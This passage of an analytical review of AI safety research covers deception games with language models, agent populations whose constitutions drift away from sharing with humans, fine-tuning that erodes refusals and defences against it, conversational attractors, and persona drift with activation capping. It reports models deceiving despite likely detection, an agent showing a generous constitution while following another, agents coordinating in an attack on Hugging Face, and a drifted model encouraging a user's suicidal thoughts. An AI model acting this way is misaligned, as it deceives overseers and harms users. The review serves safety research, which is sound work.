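These results follow rigorously from the assumed sets of beliefs, but the experiments only partly address whether language models have beliefs of this form. Xu and colleagues had six language models make repeated choices, showing them the ten most recent outcomes and leaving their parameters unchanged. In the approval game, the models became reliably honest only where the theory predicts it. They often got stuck agreeing when users rewarded both answers, and switched most when users rewarded neither. This suggests that the models may have such beliefs, but a model that simply repeated whatever had just earned approval, and switched after disapproval, would produce much the same pattern.

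In the deception game, a system prompt (standing instructions at the start of the conversation) told each model what to believe about the risk. The overconfident models kept deceiving nearly 100% of the time even as detection became almost certain, while the pessimistic ones almost never deceived. The experiment shows that instructed beliefs can override evidence in the conversation, but it doesn't show that training produces such beliefs. Xu and colleagues propose designing AI systems that can't form the beliefs that would justify unsafe actions. That would require developers to control what a network can believe, which is much harder than writing a prompt.

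### People whose skills change

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same model always produces the same data, whenever someone deploys it. This can't hold if people learn or forget as they use the system. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a person with skill x who hands a share p of their tasks to an AI system of skill A, where all three lie between 0 and 1:

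dx/dt = x(1 − x)[(1 − p)(1 − x) − Δpx],

dp/dt = κp(1 − p)[(1 − x)² − (1 − A)²].

People's skill grows with practice and decays when they delegate, and Δ sets the strength of the decay. They delegate more when the AI system makes smaller errors than they do and less when it makes larger ones, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

If the share of tasks a person delegates never changes, their skill settles at a single level from every starting point. With Δ = 2, someone who always delegates 20% of their tasks ends at a skill of 0.67. When the share adapts, Huang and Vishnoi prove that there are two attractors, one with full skill and no delegation and one with no skill and complete delegation. A curve through a third, unstable equilibrium separates their basins. With A = 0.5, Δ = 2 and κ = 3, a person of skill 0.4 who starts by delegating 20% of tasks ends at full skill, but one who starts at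 30% loses the skill completely.

They also prove that a better AI system enlarges the low-skill basin. As A rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the unstable equilibrium moves from 33% delegation to 11%. Someone who starts out less skilled than the AI system may do better with it at first, but they always end up doing worse than they would have without it. This loss fades for people in the high-skill basin and is permanent for the others.

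The model's equations are also assumptions. Huang and Vishnoi chose them partly for tractability and have not fitted them to data on real people. Skill falls all the way to zero only because the model sets the default skill to zero and assumes that people learn nothing from the AI system's answers. If people do learn from the answers, the bad attractor moves up to a skill between 0 and A. The two basins also appear in variants with several skills or noisy delegation decisions, but the evidence for this comes from simulations. The existence of two regimes seems more credible than any particular position of the boundary between them.

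Many safety proposals rely on people to notice when a system has left the safe region and to correct it. If people delegate more of the checking as the system improves, and lose skill at it, the corrective force weakens just when the system appears to be doing well. The alignment equation in the first section leaves this out because it gives checking a constant strength T.

### Agents that compete and change

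A system may also share its environment with other AI agents, whose principles can change too. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this in a game with AI-run farms. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and a farm needs to trade with one of the other kind to make beer. Each farm sends part of its beer to humans and invests the rest in expansion, so generosity to humans slows its growth. New farms inherit the written principles, or constitution, of the farm that founded them, so selection works against generosity.

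Chassang first analyses a simplified version with a very large population. Simple altruists, who share with humans and trade with anyone, lose to selfish farms. Enforcers, who refuse to trade with selfish farms, do better. But a farm that shares without enforcing faces no penalty, so enforcement can decay, and altruism can then decay too. A stricter type, the norm enforcer, also refuses to trade with anyone whose rules are weaker. Chassang proves that a population of norm enforcers drives out any sufficiently small group of newcomers.

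That guarantee fails in a finite population where principles keep changing at random. If norm enforcers give half of their beer to humans, they outgrow selfish farms only while selfish farms make up less than a third of the population, so the selfish state has the larger basin. As in the two-well landscape with noise, resisting each small disturbance isn't enough when disturbances never stop. Chassang proves that when random changes are very rare, the share of time the population spends in the all-enforcer state shrinks exponentially with population size. With only ten farms, that share is about 0.2%. The proof assumes that selfish farms turn into enforcers as often as enforcers turn selfish, which Chassang considers optimistic.

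The proposed remedy is a pragmatic norm enforcer, which shares and enforces only when its own type has a large enough majority, and otherwise behaves selfishly. With two types and very rare changes, the population then spends at least half the time in the all-pragmatic state. However, humans get nothing from pragmatic farms while the type is in a minority. If the farms give at most half of their beer, the proof requires them to behave selfishly until they make up two-thirds of the population.

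Chassang also ran the game for 100 rounds with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making the decisions for 100 farms. In each round, 40 farms died and the model revised every constitution. Each farm also had a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one principle from scratch. The pragmatic farms were less extreme than in the theory, and their constitution told them to send humans 30% even when a trading partner shared nothing. Each row below averages ten runs in which every farm began with the same constitution.

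| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Beer produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 |
| Altruistic enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 |

All four constitutions required farms to send at least half of their beer to humans, though the pragmatic one made this conditional on the partner. In the last 20 rounds, the other three groups sent about 6%. The pragmatic farms sent more throughout, but their share also declined. Few constitutions became openly selfish. Revisions weakened the commitment to humans, attached conditions to it or displaced it with notes about which seeds grew best.

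Chassang set the rates of death and rewriting high so that the simulations would need less computation, so the speed of the decline is weak evidence about real systems. Chassang also assumes that agents spread by winning resources, and compares this with the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents coordinated through a shared message board. Those agents apparently didn't make full copies of themselves, but they passed on goals and techniques, and one adopted an earlier agent's mistaken account of how their task was scored. Ideas can spread this way much faster than farms can expand.

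Enforcement works only if production stays spread across many agents that need one another, and if each agent can read its partner's constitution before trading. An agent that displayed a generous constitution but followed a different one would pass every check in the model.

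## Safe regions in the weights of language models, and why further training leaves them

The two-well learner had one parameter, so anyone could see where its safe region ended. A language model has billions of parameters, usually called weights, and nobody can write down which settings of them are safe. Researchers have to change the weights, test how the altered model behaves and infer the region from the results. Much of this work concerns accidental damage. Developers fine-tune chatbots on harmless material, such as maths problems or summaries of conversations, and find that the chatbots then refuse fewer harmful requests. (A chatbot can also drift out of character during a conversation while its weights stay fixed, which is a separate problem.)

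### A flat region with a steep edge

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) made an early map of such a region in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*. They took four open chat models with 7 or 8 billion weights and shifted all of each model's weights in a random direction, scaling the change in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. They then tested the models on 80 harmful requests. The models kept refusing about as reliably as before until the change reached a certain size. Just beyond that size, their safety collapsed almost completely.

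Peng and colleagues called the flat part a "safety basin". It is a region of weights where the model stays safe, but it isn't a basin of attraction, because nothing draws the weights back when training moves them. The experiment shows only how far the region extends in random directions.

They also scored each model by its average safety over random changes of up to half the size of its weights. Unchanged, the four models seemed similarly safe, complying with between 0.19% and 2.5% of 520 harmful requests. Their scores differed more clearly, and models with higher scores were safer after fine-tuning. They detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can misclassify responses. For example, a model without safety training was counted as refusing when it merely repeated its instructions.

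Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured how wide these regions are for several abilities. They added random noise with standard deviation α to every weight of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The safety score stayed at its maximum up to α = 0.001, and the scores for maths and general knowledge didn't change up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.74 at α = 0.004 and to 0.11 at 0.0055. The smallest model in the family, with half a billion weights, had no clear flat region. The 32-billion-weight model's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight model's.

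Part of the steepness comes from how the tests are graded. The score on a test that counts refusals doesn't change until a refusal turns into an answer. When Chen and colleagues used a test based on the probabilities of answers, the landscape was smooth. A developer who tracks the probability of refusal may therefore notice safety weakening earlier than one who counts refusals. Chen and colleagues argue that grading doesn't fully explain the steepness, because altered models inside the flat region often word their answers differently and still get them right.

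### Why a wide basin protects so little

Random changes to the weights are a mild test of a safe region. If each of n weights changes by a random amount with standard deviation σ, the whole change has length σ√n, but its component along any fixed direction is only about σ. Suppose safety fails once the weights move more than one unit along a single direction. In a model with 7 billion weights, a random change typically has to be about 84,000 (√n) times as long as a change aimed along that direction to make safety fail.

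Chen and colleagues searched for the direction in which changing the weights did the most damage. In every model they examined, even the smallest step they plotted in that direction destroyed all the abilities they measured. The same weights therefore have a wide safety margin by one measure and almost none by another.

They also derived a bound that covers every direction. It applies to a "smoothed" model, which adds fresh random noise of standard deviation σ to its weights before answering. If this model's average safety score is p, and fine-tuning then moves the weights by a distance D, the new score is at least

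Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The proof makes no assumption about the training data, which is unusual and valuable.

The difficulty is that the guaranteed score drops quickly as D grows. With p = 0.9, it falls to 0.5 when D is 1.28σ. The noise that the model tolerates has a length of about 84,000σ, which is some 65,000 times that distance. Chen and colleagues give σ as 0.003 in one place and 0.03 in another, but the ratio is the same for both. If fine-tuning changed each weight by just 0.00001, D would be about 0.84, and the guaranteed score would be practically zero for either value of σ. They themselves call the guarantee loose, and it has to be, since it also holds for the worst direction of change in the weights.

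Real fine-tuning falls between the random case and the worst case. Chen and colleagues followed the line from Qwen2.5-7B to a version that its developers had trained further on similar data, and safety held up about as well as in random directions. The safe region was narrower along the line to a version trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions from a different source. They suggest widening the safe region before fine-tuning, and tried this on a small model with 127 million weights by adding noise to the weights throughout its original training. During fine-tuning, that model lost less of its earlier ability than models trained in other ways.

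Harmless fine-tuning also leaves a model less room to change safely in later training. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, computed Peng and colleagues' score before and after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 ordinary instructions. The score fell from 78.5 to 57.0, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 2.1% to 12.7%. When they selected examples whose gradients were close to the median size, the score fell only to 65.5 and the share rose to 5.8%. The lower score means that training has moved the model to weights where safety is already weaker or the edge of the basin is closer. They describe this as a narrower basin, although the set of safe weights does not change.

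The distance to the edge of the safe region also depends on which way the weights move. *AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an alignment direction as the difference in weights between a chat model and its version from before safety training. Moving the weights along this direction largely preserved safety, whereas moving them in harmful directions, which were almost at right angles to it, soon destroyed safety. The method penalises all movement at right angles to the alignment direction. In tests with Llama-2-7B on data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples, it cut the average share of unsafe answers from 21.5% to 4.1% without reducing accuracy on the task. But in a space of billions of dimensions, almost every direction is nearly at right angles to a given line, so some of the benefit may come simply from keeping the weights near their starting point.

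### Removing the part of an update that conflicts with safety

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective defence, which computes two gradients at every training step. The first is the gradient of the task loss on a batch of the user's data, and the second is the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model is likely to refuse a harmful request. A single example of a harmful request and a refusal is enough to compute the safety gradient.

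If a step down the task gradient would not raise the safety loss, the method takes the step unchanged. Otherwise, it first removes the conflicting part. It arranges the safety gradient as one matrix per block of weights, finds about ten of the strongest directions in each matrix, and subtracts the task gradient's components in those directions.

This closely resembles a barrier condition. If h is a constant minus the safety loss, the method is meant to keep dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which is stricter than the usual barrier condition or projected gradient flow requires.

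The results were strong after five passes through harmless training data. The middle columns give the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

| Model and task | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With projection | Task score, ordinary | Task score, with projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 0.849 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 1.5% | 28.5% | 0.0% | 0.983 | 0.980 |
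| Mistral-7B, maths | 23.6% | 29.4% | 1.8% | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| Mistral-7B, code | 23.6% | 34.5% | 4.2% | 0.856 | 0.851 |

Fine-tuning with projection made Mistral's model much safer than it was before fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to training steps that happen to improve safety, which the method leaves unchanged. In another test, on Llama-3.1-8B with training data that included harmful examples, the method increased computing time by about 28%.

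They also prove a bound. Suppose the step size is η and the safety loss curves by at most K in any direction. If the corrected task gradient ĝ is exactly at right angles to the safety gradient, one step can raise the safety loss by at most

Kη²|ĝ|²/2.

The remaining rise comes only from curvature. Halving the step size quarters the bound on the rise from each step, but covering the same distance takes twice as many steps, so the bound on the total rise is halved. In the limit of continuous motion, the safety loss can't rise at all.

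This theorem doesn't guarantee that the models in the experiments stay safe, for three reasons. The ten strongest directions contain only about 85% of the safety gradient's squared size in Llama, so the corrected step isn't exactly at right angles to the full gradient. The experiments also used the optimiser AdamW, which rescales each weight's update separately and can reintroduce a component that the projection removed. Finally, the safety loss measures the probability of particular refusals, so it could stay low while the model becomes less honest or gives worse medical advice.

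### Does safety have directions of its own?

The projection worked with little loss of task performance because a few directions accounted for most of the safety gradient. In Llama, the ten strongest directions accounted for only 45% of the maths gradient and 35% of the coding gradient. Zhang and colleagues conclude that safety occupies a small subspace, a flat slice of the weight space with far fewer dimensions than the whole. But a gradient computed from a short text can't have more independent directions in any weight matrix than the text has tokens (words or pieces of words). Refusals tend to be short and alike, so they would produce a concentrated gradient even if safety were spread widely.

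Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether safety has its own subspace in the weights of five Llama and Qwen models. They took the difference between a model's weights before and after alignment training and extracted its strongest directions. Harmful training and maths training had about the same share of their updates in these directions, whereas harmful training should have had a larger share if the directions were specific to safety. Moving the weights along these directions had larger effects than moving them along random ones, but it both improved maths and increased harm.

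Ponkshe and colleagues then fine-tuned models on maths problems mixed with some harmful examples and removed the supposed safety directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did the gain in maths, and removing the chosen directions suppressed harm no more selectively than removing random ones. When they compared whole updates in the aligned models, the update from harmful training overlapped more with the update from maths training than with the reverse of the alignment update. They conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, so filters based on a fixed subspace will reduce usefulness about as much as they improve safety.

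These findings can be reconciled with those of Zhang and colleagues. Ponkshe and colleagues looked for one set of directions that would separate safety from everything else over an entire fine-tuning run. The projection method needs much less. At any given weights, a small step at right angles to the gradient of a smooth safety loss hardly changes that loss, however entangled safety and maths are. The effect of entanglement appears instead in the model's maths accuracy, which dropped noticeably when Zhang and colleagues removed 100 or 1,000 directions instead of ten or twenty.

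A newer method deals with the entanglement by changing the coordinates that describe the weights. Suppose safety depends on the sum of two weights, a + b. Freezing a doesn't protect the sum, because training can still change b. If the coordinates are instead a + b and a − b, we can freeze the sum and train only the difference. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, construct such coordinates from the network's internal activity as it processes harmful requests and refusals. They then freeze the 10% of coordinates to which the safety loss is most sensitive and train the rest.

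In tests on Llama-2-7B with four kinds of attack, the average harm score was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing 10% of the original weights reduced it to 34.0, and freezing half reduced it to 18.4. Freezing 10% of the new coordinates reduced it to 14.7. Protecting safety therefore may not require freezing most of the model, even though safety hasn't been located in individual weights. But new coordinates can't help when the task itself requires changing a + b. The method also computes its coordinates only once, before fine-tuning, so it relies on the important directions staying roughly the same during training.

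### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that this assumption fails, and that training can damage safety even when its first step avoids every sensitive direction. They note that harmless training often affects safety, although a simple calculation suggests it almost never should. If a model has n weights and safety depends on d directions, a random update has on average only a fraction d/n of its squared length in those directions, which is tiny for a model with billions of weights and few sensitive directions.

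Their explanation assumes that the model's safety behaviour is optimal before fine-tuning, at weights θ\*. For a small change Δθ, the loss of safety is then approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to each change in the weights. Write g for the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at θ\*, H for the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and P for the projection onto the d most sensitive directions. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

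- Safety is concentrated. Each of the d directions has a sensitivity of at least λ, and the sensitivities of all other directions add up to at most a small number ε.
- The first step looks safe, because the gradient's component in the sensitive directions, |Pg|, is at most ε.
- The path bends towards the sensitive directions, because |F^½PHg| is at least some γ above zero.

The quantity Hg in the third part is the acceleration of the weights. Under gradient flow, they move by

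θ(t) − θ\* = −tg + ½t²Hg + terms of order t³.

The first term is the initial velocity, which the second part of the condition keeps almost entirely out of the sensitive directions. The next term bends the path and grows as t². The loss of safety depends on the square of the movement in sensitive directions, so it grows as t⁴. Springer and colleagues call this the quartic law and describe the damage as structurally inevitable when the condition holds.

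Two weights are enough to see the mechanism. Let the fine-tuning loss be

L = x + cxy,

with both weights starting at zero. Let y be the only sensitive direction, so that the loss of safety is λy²/2. Gradient flow gives

dx/dt = −1 − cy,  dy/dt = −cx.

At the start dy/dt is zero, so checking the first gradient would not reveal a problem. But after time t, x is about −t, so dy/dt is about ct, y is about ct²/2, and the loss of safety is about λc²t⁴/8. Training for ten times as long multiplies this loss by about ten thousand. A developer who saw almost no damage in a short trial could badly underestimate the effect of the full run.

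### How far the quartic law reaches

The law holds only for short times. The exact solution of the example is y = (cosh(ct) − 1)/c. The approximation ct²/2 is 8% too low when ct = 1 and half the true value when ct = 3, because y is by then growing exponentially. In other examples, y grows more slowly than the law predicts. If the fine-tuning loss also contains a term my²/2, which pulls y back towards zero, y eventually grows as ct/m and the loss of safety as t², as long as x is still about −t. If x stops moving because the model has learned its task, y stops too. For the law to hold, t must also be large enough for the bend to outweigh any small sensitive component of the first gradient.

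In the example, projection prevents the drift. If the trainer removes the y component from every update, y stays at zero and x keeps falling, so the model learns without becoming less safe. Curvature in the fine-tuning loss is therefore not enough to make projection fail. The argument against projection depends on the sensitive directions rotating as the weights change.

The sensitive direction rotates if the loss of safety is λ(y − κx²)²/2, because the safe states then form a curved valley, y = κx². At the start, y is still the only sensitive direction. A trainer who uses a fixed projection to remove the y component moves straight along y = 0 while the valley curves away, and the loss of safety grows with the same fourth power, as λκ²t⁴/2. A trainer who recomputes the sensitive direction at every step follows the valley. With steps of size s, the weights end up only about κst off the valley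 floor, and this error vanishes as the steps shrink. The bound of Zhang and colleagues behaves similarly, and their projection, which they recompute at every step, kept working as fine-tuning went on for more epochs (passes through the data).

Springer and colleagues describe current defences as fundamentally insufficient, but they acknowledge that their argument might not apply to continually updated projections. Their conclusion fits methods that choose their protected directions once. Even for those methods, it depends on how fast the directions rotate in real models, which their experiments don't measure.

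The curved valley also exposes a gap in the proof of the quartic law. Without any projection, the weights follow y = ct²/2 and x = −t, so the loss of safety is about λ(c/2 − κ)²t⁴/2. If κ equals c/2, the valley bends just as the path does, and the loss grows only as t⁸, even though all three parts of the condition still hold. A fixed projection would then cause damage of λc²t⁴/8, which it was meant to prevent. Springer and colleagues miss this case because their proof subtracts an error term of order t³ from a quantity of order t⁴. For small t the error term is larger, so the proof doesn't establish the law. Fourth-power growth is still the typical outcome in this example, since an exact match between valley and path would be a coincidence, but "inevitable" is too strong. In their appendix, they treat rotation separately and find that it contributes a term of order t², the same order as the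 drift, so they have to assume that the bending of the path outweighs it.

The experiments support parts of the argument. Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it. Some of this concentration was guaranteed, because an estimate built from one gradient per answer can have at most 100 independent directions. They then fine-tuned two small models on seven datasets and computed an overlap score, roughly ΔθᵀFΔθ, where Δθ is the total change in weights. When they trained all the weights, the score was mostly higher for the datasets that did more harm. One exception was a set of 100 ordinary-looking instructions, which did a great deal of harm without a clearly higher score.

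The score didn't track harm for low-rank fine-tuning, a very common method that uses fewer computing resources because it trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Springer and colleagues suggest that low-rank training introduces new dominant directions, which make the original F a poor guide. Their data also show that not every fine-tuning run does damage. On a scale from 1 to 5, the Llama model's harmfulness was 1.11 before training and 1.10 after low-rank training on either maths problems or dialogue summaries.

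Neither experiment tested whether the path bends, which is the new part of the theory. A high overlap score shows that the weights ended up displaced in sensitive directions, but they could have moved that way from the first step. Springer and colleagues say that a second-order analysis currently takes too much computation. Estimating Hg at the starting point might take less than they suggest, since it needs only two gradients, one at θ\* and one a short distance away along g. Dividing the difference between them by that distance and multiplying by the length of g gives an approximation of Hg. Projecting the result onto the sensitive directions would be harder.

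Zhang and colleagues' measurements of ordinary fine-tuning give a rough idea of how damage grows over longer runs. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B on maths, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five epochs and 14.5% after twenty. Training on code raised it to 28.5% and 45.0% over the same periods. Four times as much training therefore roughly doubled the increase for maths and multiplied it by 1.6 for code. Fourth-power growth would have multiplied it by 256, which for maths would mean an impossible failure rate of more than 1,500%. This doesn't refute the fourth-power law, which concerns a different measure of safety and only the start of training, but extrapolating the law to these longer runs would greatly overestimate the damage.

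## Attractors and barriers in language models during use

A chatbot's weights normally stay fixed during use, but its state changes with every message. The state here is the text of the conversation and the activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes that text. The model itself is the law of motion, because it generates the next message from the conversation so far, and that message then becomes part of the conversation. When two models talk to each other, this loop can run without human input, so such conversations are a natural place to look for attractors.

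### Debates between models

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of language models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. One speaker supported a position and the other opposed it. In some debates both speakers were copies of the same model (self-play), and in others they were different models.

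To compare conversations, Ko and Geiping used a sentence encoder, a network that turns each message into a list of 384 numbers (an embedding) so that similar messages get similar lists. They subtracted each topic's average embedding to reduce the topic's influence. In self-play, the conversations started close together and moved apart, and each model's final messages tended to land in a region of their own, which they call an "attractor-like basin". These regions looked much the same when they repeated some debates with new random seeds, gave the speakers neutral roles or used a different encoder.

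Their separation score takes the average squared distance between a model's endpoints and those of the nearest other model, and divides it by the spread of the model's own endpoints. The scores ranged from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, and Ko and Geiping treat any score above 1 as a sign of separation. However, the score can't be below 1. If the two models' endpoints have spreads W₁ and W₂ (mean squared distances from their own centres) and the centres are a distance D apart, then

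score = (W₁ + W₂ + D²)/W₁.

Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight models scored lower. The published figures imply that the centre of Nemotron's region is only about half as far from its nearest neighbour's centre as Nemotron's endpoints typically are from their own centre. Even for Gemini Flash, the two distances are about equal. The scores are therefore much weaker evidence of distinct regions than they appear. The regions may still be distinct, since clouds of points in 384 dimensions can be easy to tell apart even when their centres are close.

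When different models debated, their final messages were on average 24% closer together than in self-play. Ko and Geiping also measured which model had moved. Let s₁ and s₂ be the self-play endpoints of two models on the same topic, and m the endpoint of the first model when it debates the second. The pull on the first model is

α = (m − s₁)·(s₂ − s₁)/|s₂ − s₁|².

α is 0 if the model has not moved towards its partner's usual endpoint and 1 if it has moved the whole way. On average, α was 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano and 0.27 for Claude Haiku.

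These values are probably too high, because s₁ appears in both factors of the numerator. Random variation in s₁ therefore makes α positive on average even if the partner has no influence. But this doesn't explain why Claude Haiku's value was so low, since its self-play endpoints varied a good deal. The messages also provide evidence, since Claude Haiku often commented on the conversation instead of the topic, and its partners did so more than in self-play.

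### The "spiritual bliss" state

The best-known conversational attractor is described in a report that Anthropic, Claude's developer, published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and told them little more than that they were free to do as they liked. In at least 90% of conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, strings of emoji or blank messages. Across 200 of these conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji.

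Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said nobody had trained the model for it. The state also appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though the model had a specific task or role in them. When the two copies could end their conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns, before reaching that state.

In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) looked for the same state in seven models, using 60-message conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned each stretch of 14 messages to one of six phases, and the last two counted as spiritual bliss.

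| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Reached the state in the first half and stayed |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Reached the state in the first half and stayed |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Reached the state in the first half and stayed |
| Qwen3 235B | Reached the state in the first half and stayed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mostly remained in earlier phases |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Mostly remained in earlier phases |
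| Grok 4.3 | Mostly remained in earlier phases |

The state is therefore not specific to one developer, and not every Claude model reaches it. The study's two most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answered its questionnaires but did not take part in these conversations.

Laukkonen had argued in *Positive Alignment* that researchers should look for good attractors, and this study is a first test of one. After the conversations, the models more often gave safe answers to harmful science questions, and the improvement was larger after conversations that had reached spiritual bliss. But the conversations that reached bliss came mostly from different models than those that didn't. DeepSeek also gave fewer harmful answers after a conversation about arithmetic. Lopez-Sola and colleagues therefore don't attribute the improvement to the bliss state itself.

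### Are these attractors?

A trajectory that approaches an attractor must then stay near it. A conversation can't do this if its state is the whole transcript, because the transcript only grows and never returns to an earlier state. It can converge only in some summary of the transcript, such as the embedding of the latest message. But the next message depends on the whole transcript, so two conversations whose latest messages have the same embedding can continue differently.

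A system that repeatedly ends up in the same place does not necessarily have an attractor. Suppose one system moves right at speed 1 and another moves left at speed 1, both starting from 0 with a little noise. After 20 units of time, they will always be near +20 and −20. Their endpoints are reproducible and well separated, but neither system has an attractor, because both keep moving. To rule this out, an experimenter needs to see that the system settles and that it returns after a disturbance.

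The 20-turn debates had not clearly settled, because the messages were still moving away from the original topic at the end. Their tone had also changed, with average agreement rising from 0.28 in the first three turns to 0.69 in the last three, on a scale from −1 to 1. In five of the eight models, the final messages on different topics were further apart than the first ones. The trajectories may have spread out to fill a broad attractor, or they may still have been diverging. The 60-message conversations are better evidence of an attractor, because four models stayed in the bliss state for about half the conversation.

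The debates between different models show how a partner changes the endpoint, but not what happens once the partner's influence stops. An informal experiment in the blog post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* comes closer to testing how models respond to a disturbance. When two copies of GPT-5.2 talked freely, they tended to end up designing frameworks and procedures. The experimenter then gave them a list of rules that forbade this and asked them to talk like people. They began with a natural conversation about feeling busy but unsatisfied, but by turn 22 they were building a branching decision system, even though the rules were still in force. However, when the experimenter combined the rules with a request to talk about climbing, the conversation stayed on climbing in all three runs, though it became very technical. The open model OLMo had no clear attractor.

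The bliss state appeared in 13% of Anthropic's safety tests, which also suggests that conversations can reach it from quite different starting points. The other 87% didn't reach it within 50 turns, so either they started outside the basin or they were approaching it slowly.

An embedding can also make clusters look more distinct than they are. Ko and Geiping drew their maps along the two directions in which the self-play messages varied most. In that plane, the variance between models was at least five times the variance within any one model. In all 384 dimensions, the variance within the model exceeded the variance between models for five of the eight models. They also report that endpoints group by model and not by topic, but they had already subtracted each topic's average, which removed much of any grouping by topic. *Mapping LLM attractor states*, another blog post, found five clusters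 in conversations with DeepSeek V3 but noted that the content of the input conversations largely determined them. About a fifth of the inputs were close to pornographic, and they produced a "sensual" cluster.

Embeddings can also hide differences. When Grok debated, the supporter's and opposer's messages became similar in the embedding while their positions on the topic stayed far apart. This may be the more serious problem for safety, because a conversation could look settled while the model's advice was still changing.

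On this evidence, the bliss state is plausibly an attractor for some models under open-ended prompts. The debate endpoints show only that models have recognisable habits that grow stronger over a conversation. A direct test for an attractor would be to insert unrelated messages halfway through many conversations, then measure whether the conversations move back towards their usual endpoint.

### Drift away from the assistant

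Developers train chatbots to behave like one character, a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a model has moved from that character using its activations. They had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. The Assistant Axis is the direction from the average of these role activations to the model's activations when it behaves normally as an assistant.

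Another language model then acted as the user in simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant end of the axis when the user wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own consciousness. In one case study, a model that had drifted encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

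Distance along the axis is only a rough measure of danger. The farther a role-play request moved Qwen 3 32B from the assistant end, the more likely the model was to answer a harmful question on the next turn (correlation 0.39 to 0.52). But the angel and demon personas are about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers.

Lu and colleagues also found that the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in a reply's position on the axis. They conclude that the position depends mostly on that message and much less on the model's previous position. The word "drift" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model may largely be following a conversation that is itself drifting. The feedback loop remains, however, because users write their messages in response to the model's earlier replies.

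The same finding complicates their evidence for an attractor at the assistant end. In one conversation, the first message told Qwen to act as a broker of inside information, and its position fell far from the assistant's range. After several ordinary requests for explanations, the position returned to that range. Qwen then refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently complied with earlier ones. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign of an "Assistant attractor", but the ordinary requests brought the model back. A chatbot's position changes only when someone writes to it, so it can't return on its own. The assistant can still be called an attractor under a stream of ordinary requests, but that claim depends on what users ask.

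### Activation capping

To keep a model near the assistant end, Lu and colleagues limit how far its activations can move along the axis. If h is the list of activations at one layer of the network and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, activation capping replaces h by

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along the axis and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and the position becomes 5. Activations in all other directions stay the same.

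This resembles the cap engineers place on an adaptive gain. It doesn't need a law of motion because it overwrites the activations directly, so the position at each capped layer can't be below τ, whatever the user writes. Experiments are needed to show whether this makes the text safe.

Lu and colleagues chose the limit τ by trial. They collected the positions of 912,000 earlier responses, some from the normal assistant and others from models playing roles, and tried limits at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The 25th percentile best balanced safety and ability. They note that this limit is close to the assistant's average position, so the cap must also alter activations in many ordinary replies. They also had to cap several neighbouring layers at once to get a useful effect. The best choices were 8 of 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

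With these settings, harmful replies fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to draw out harmful content. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall. Without the cap, such prompts succeeded between 65% and 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% reduction would leave a success rate of about 26% to 35%. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings by their performance on these same tests.

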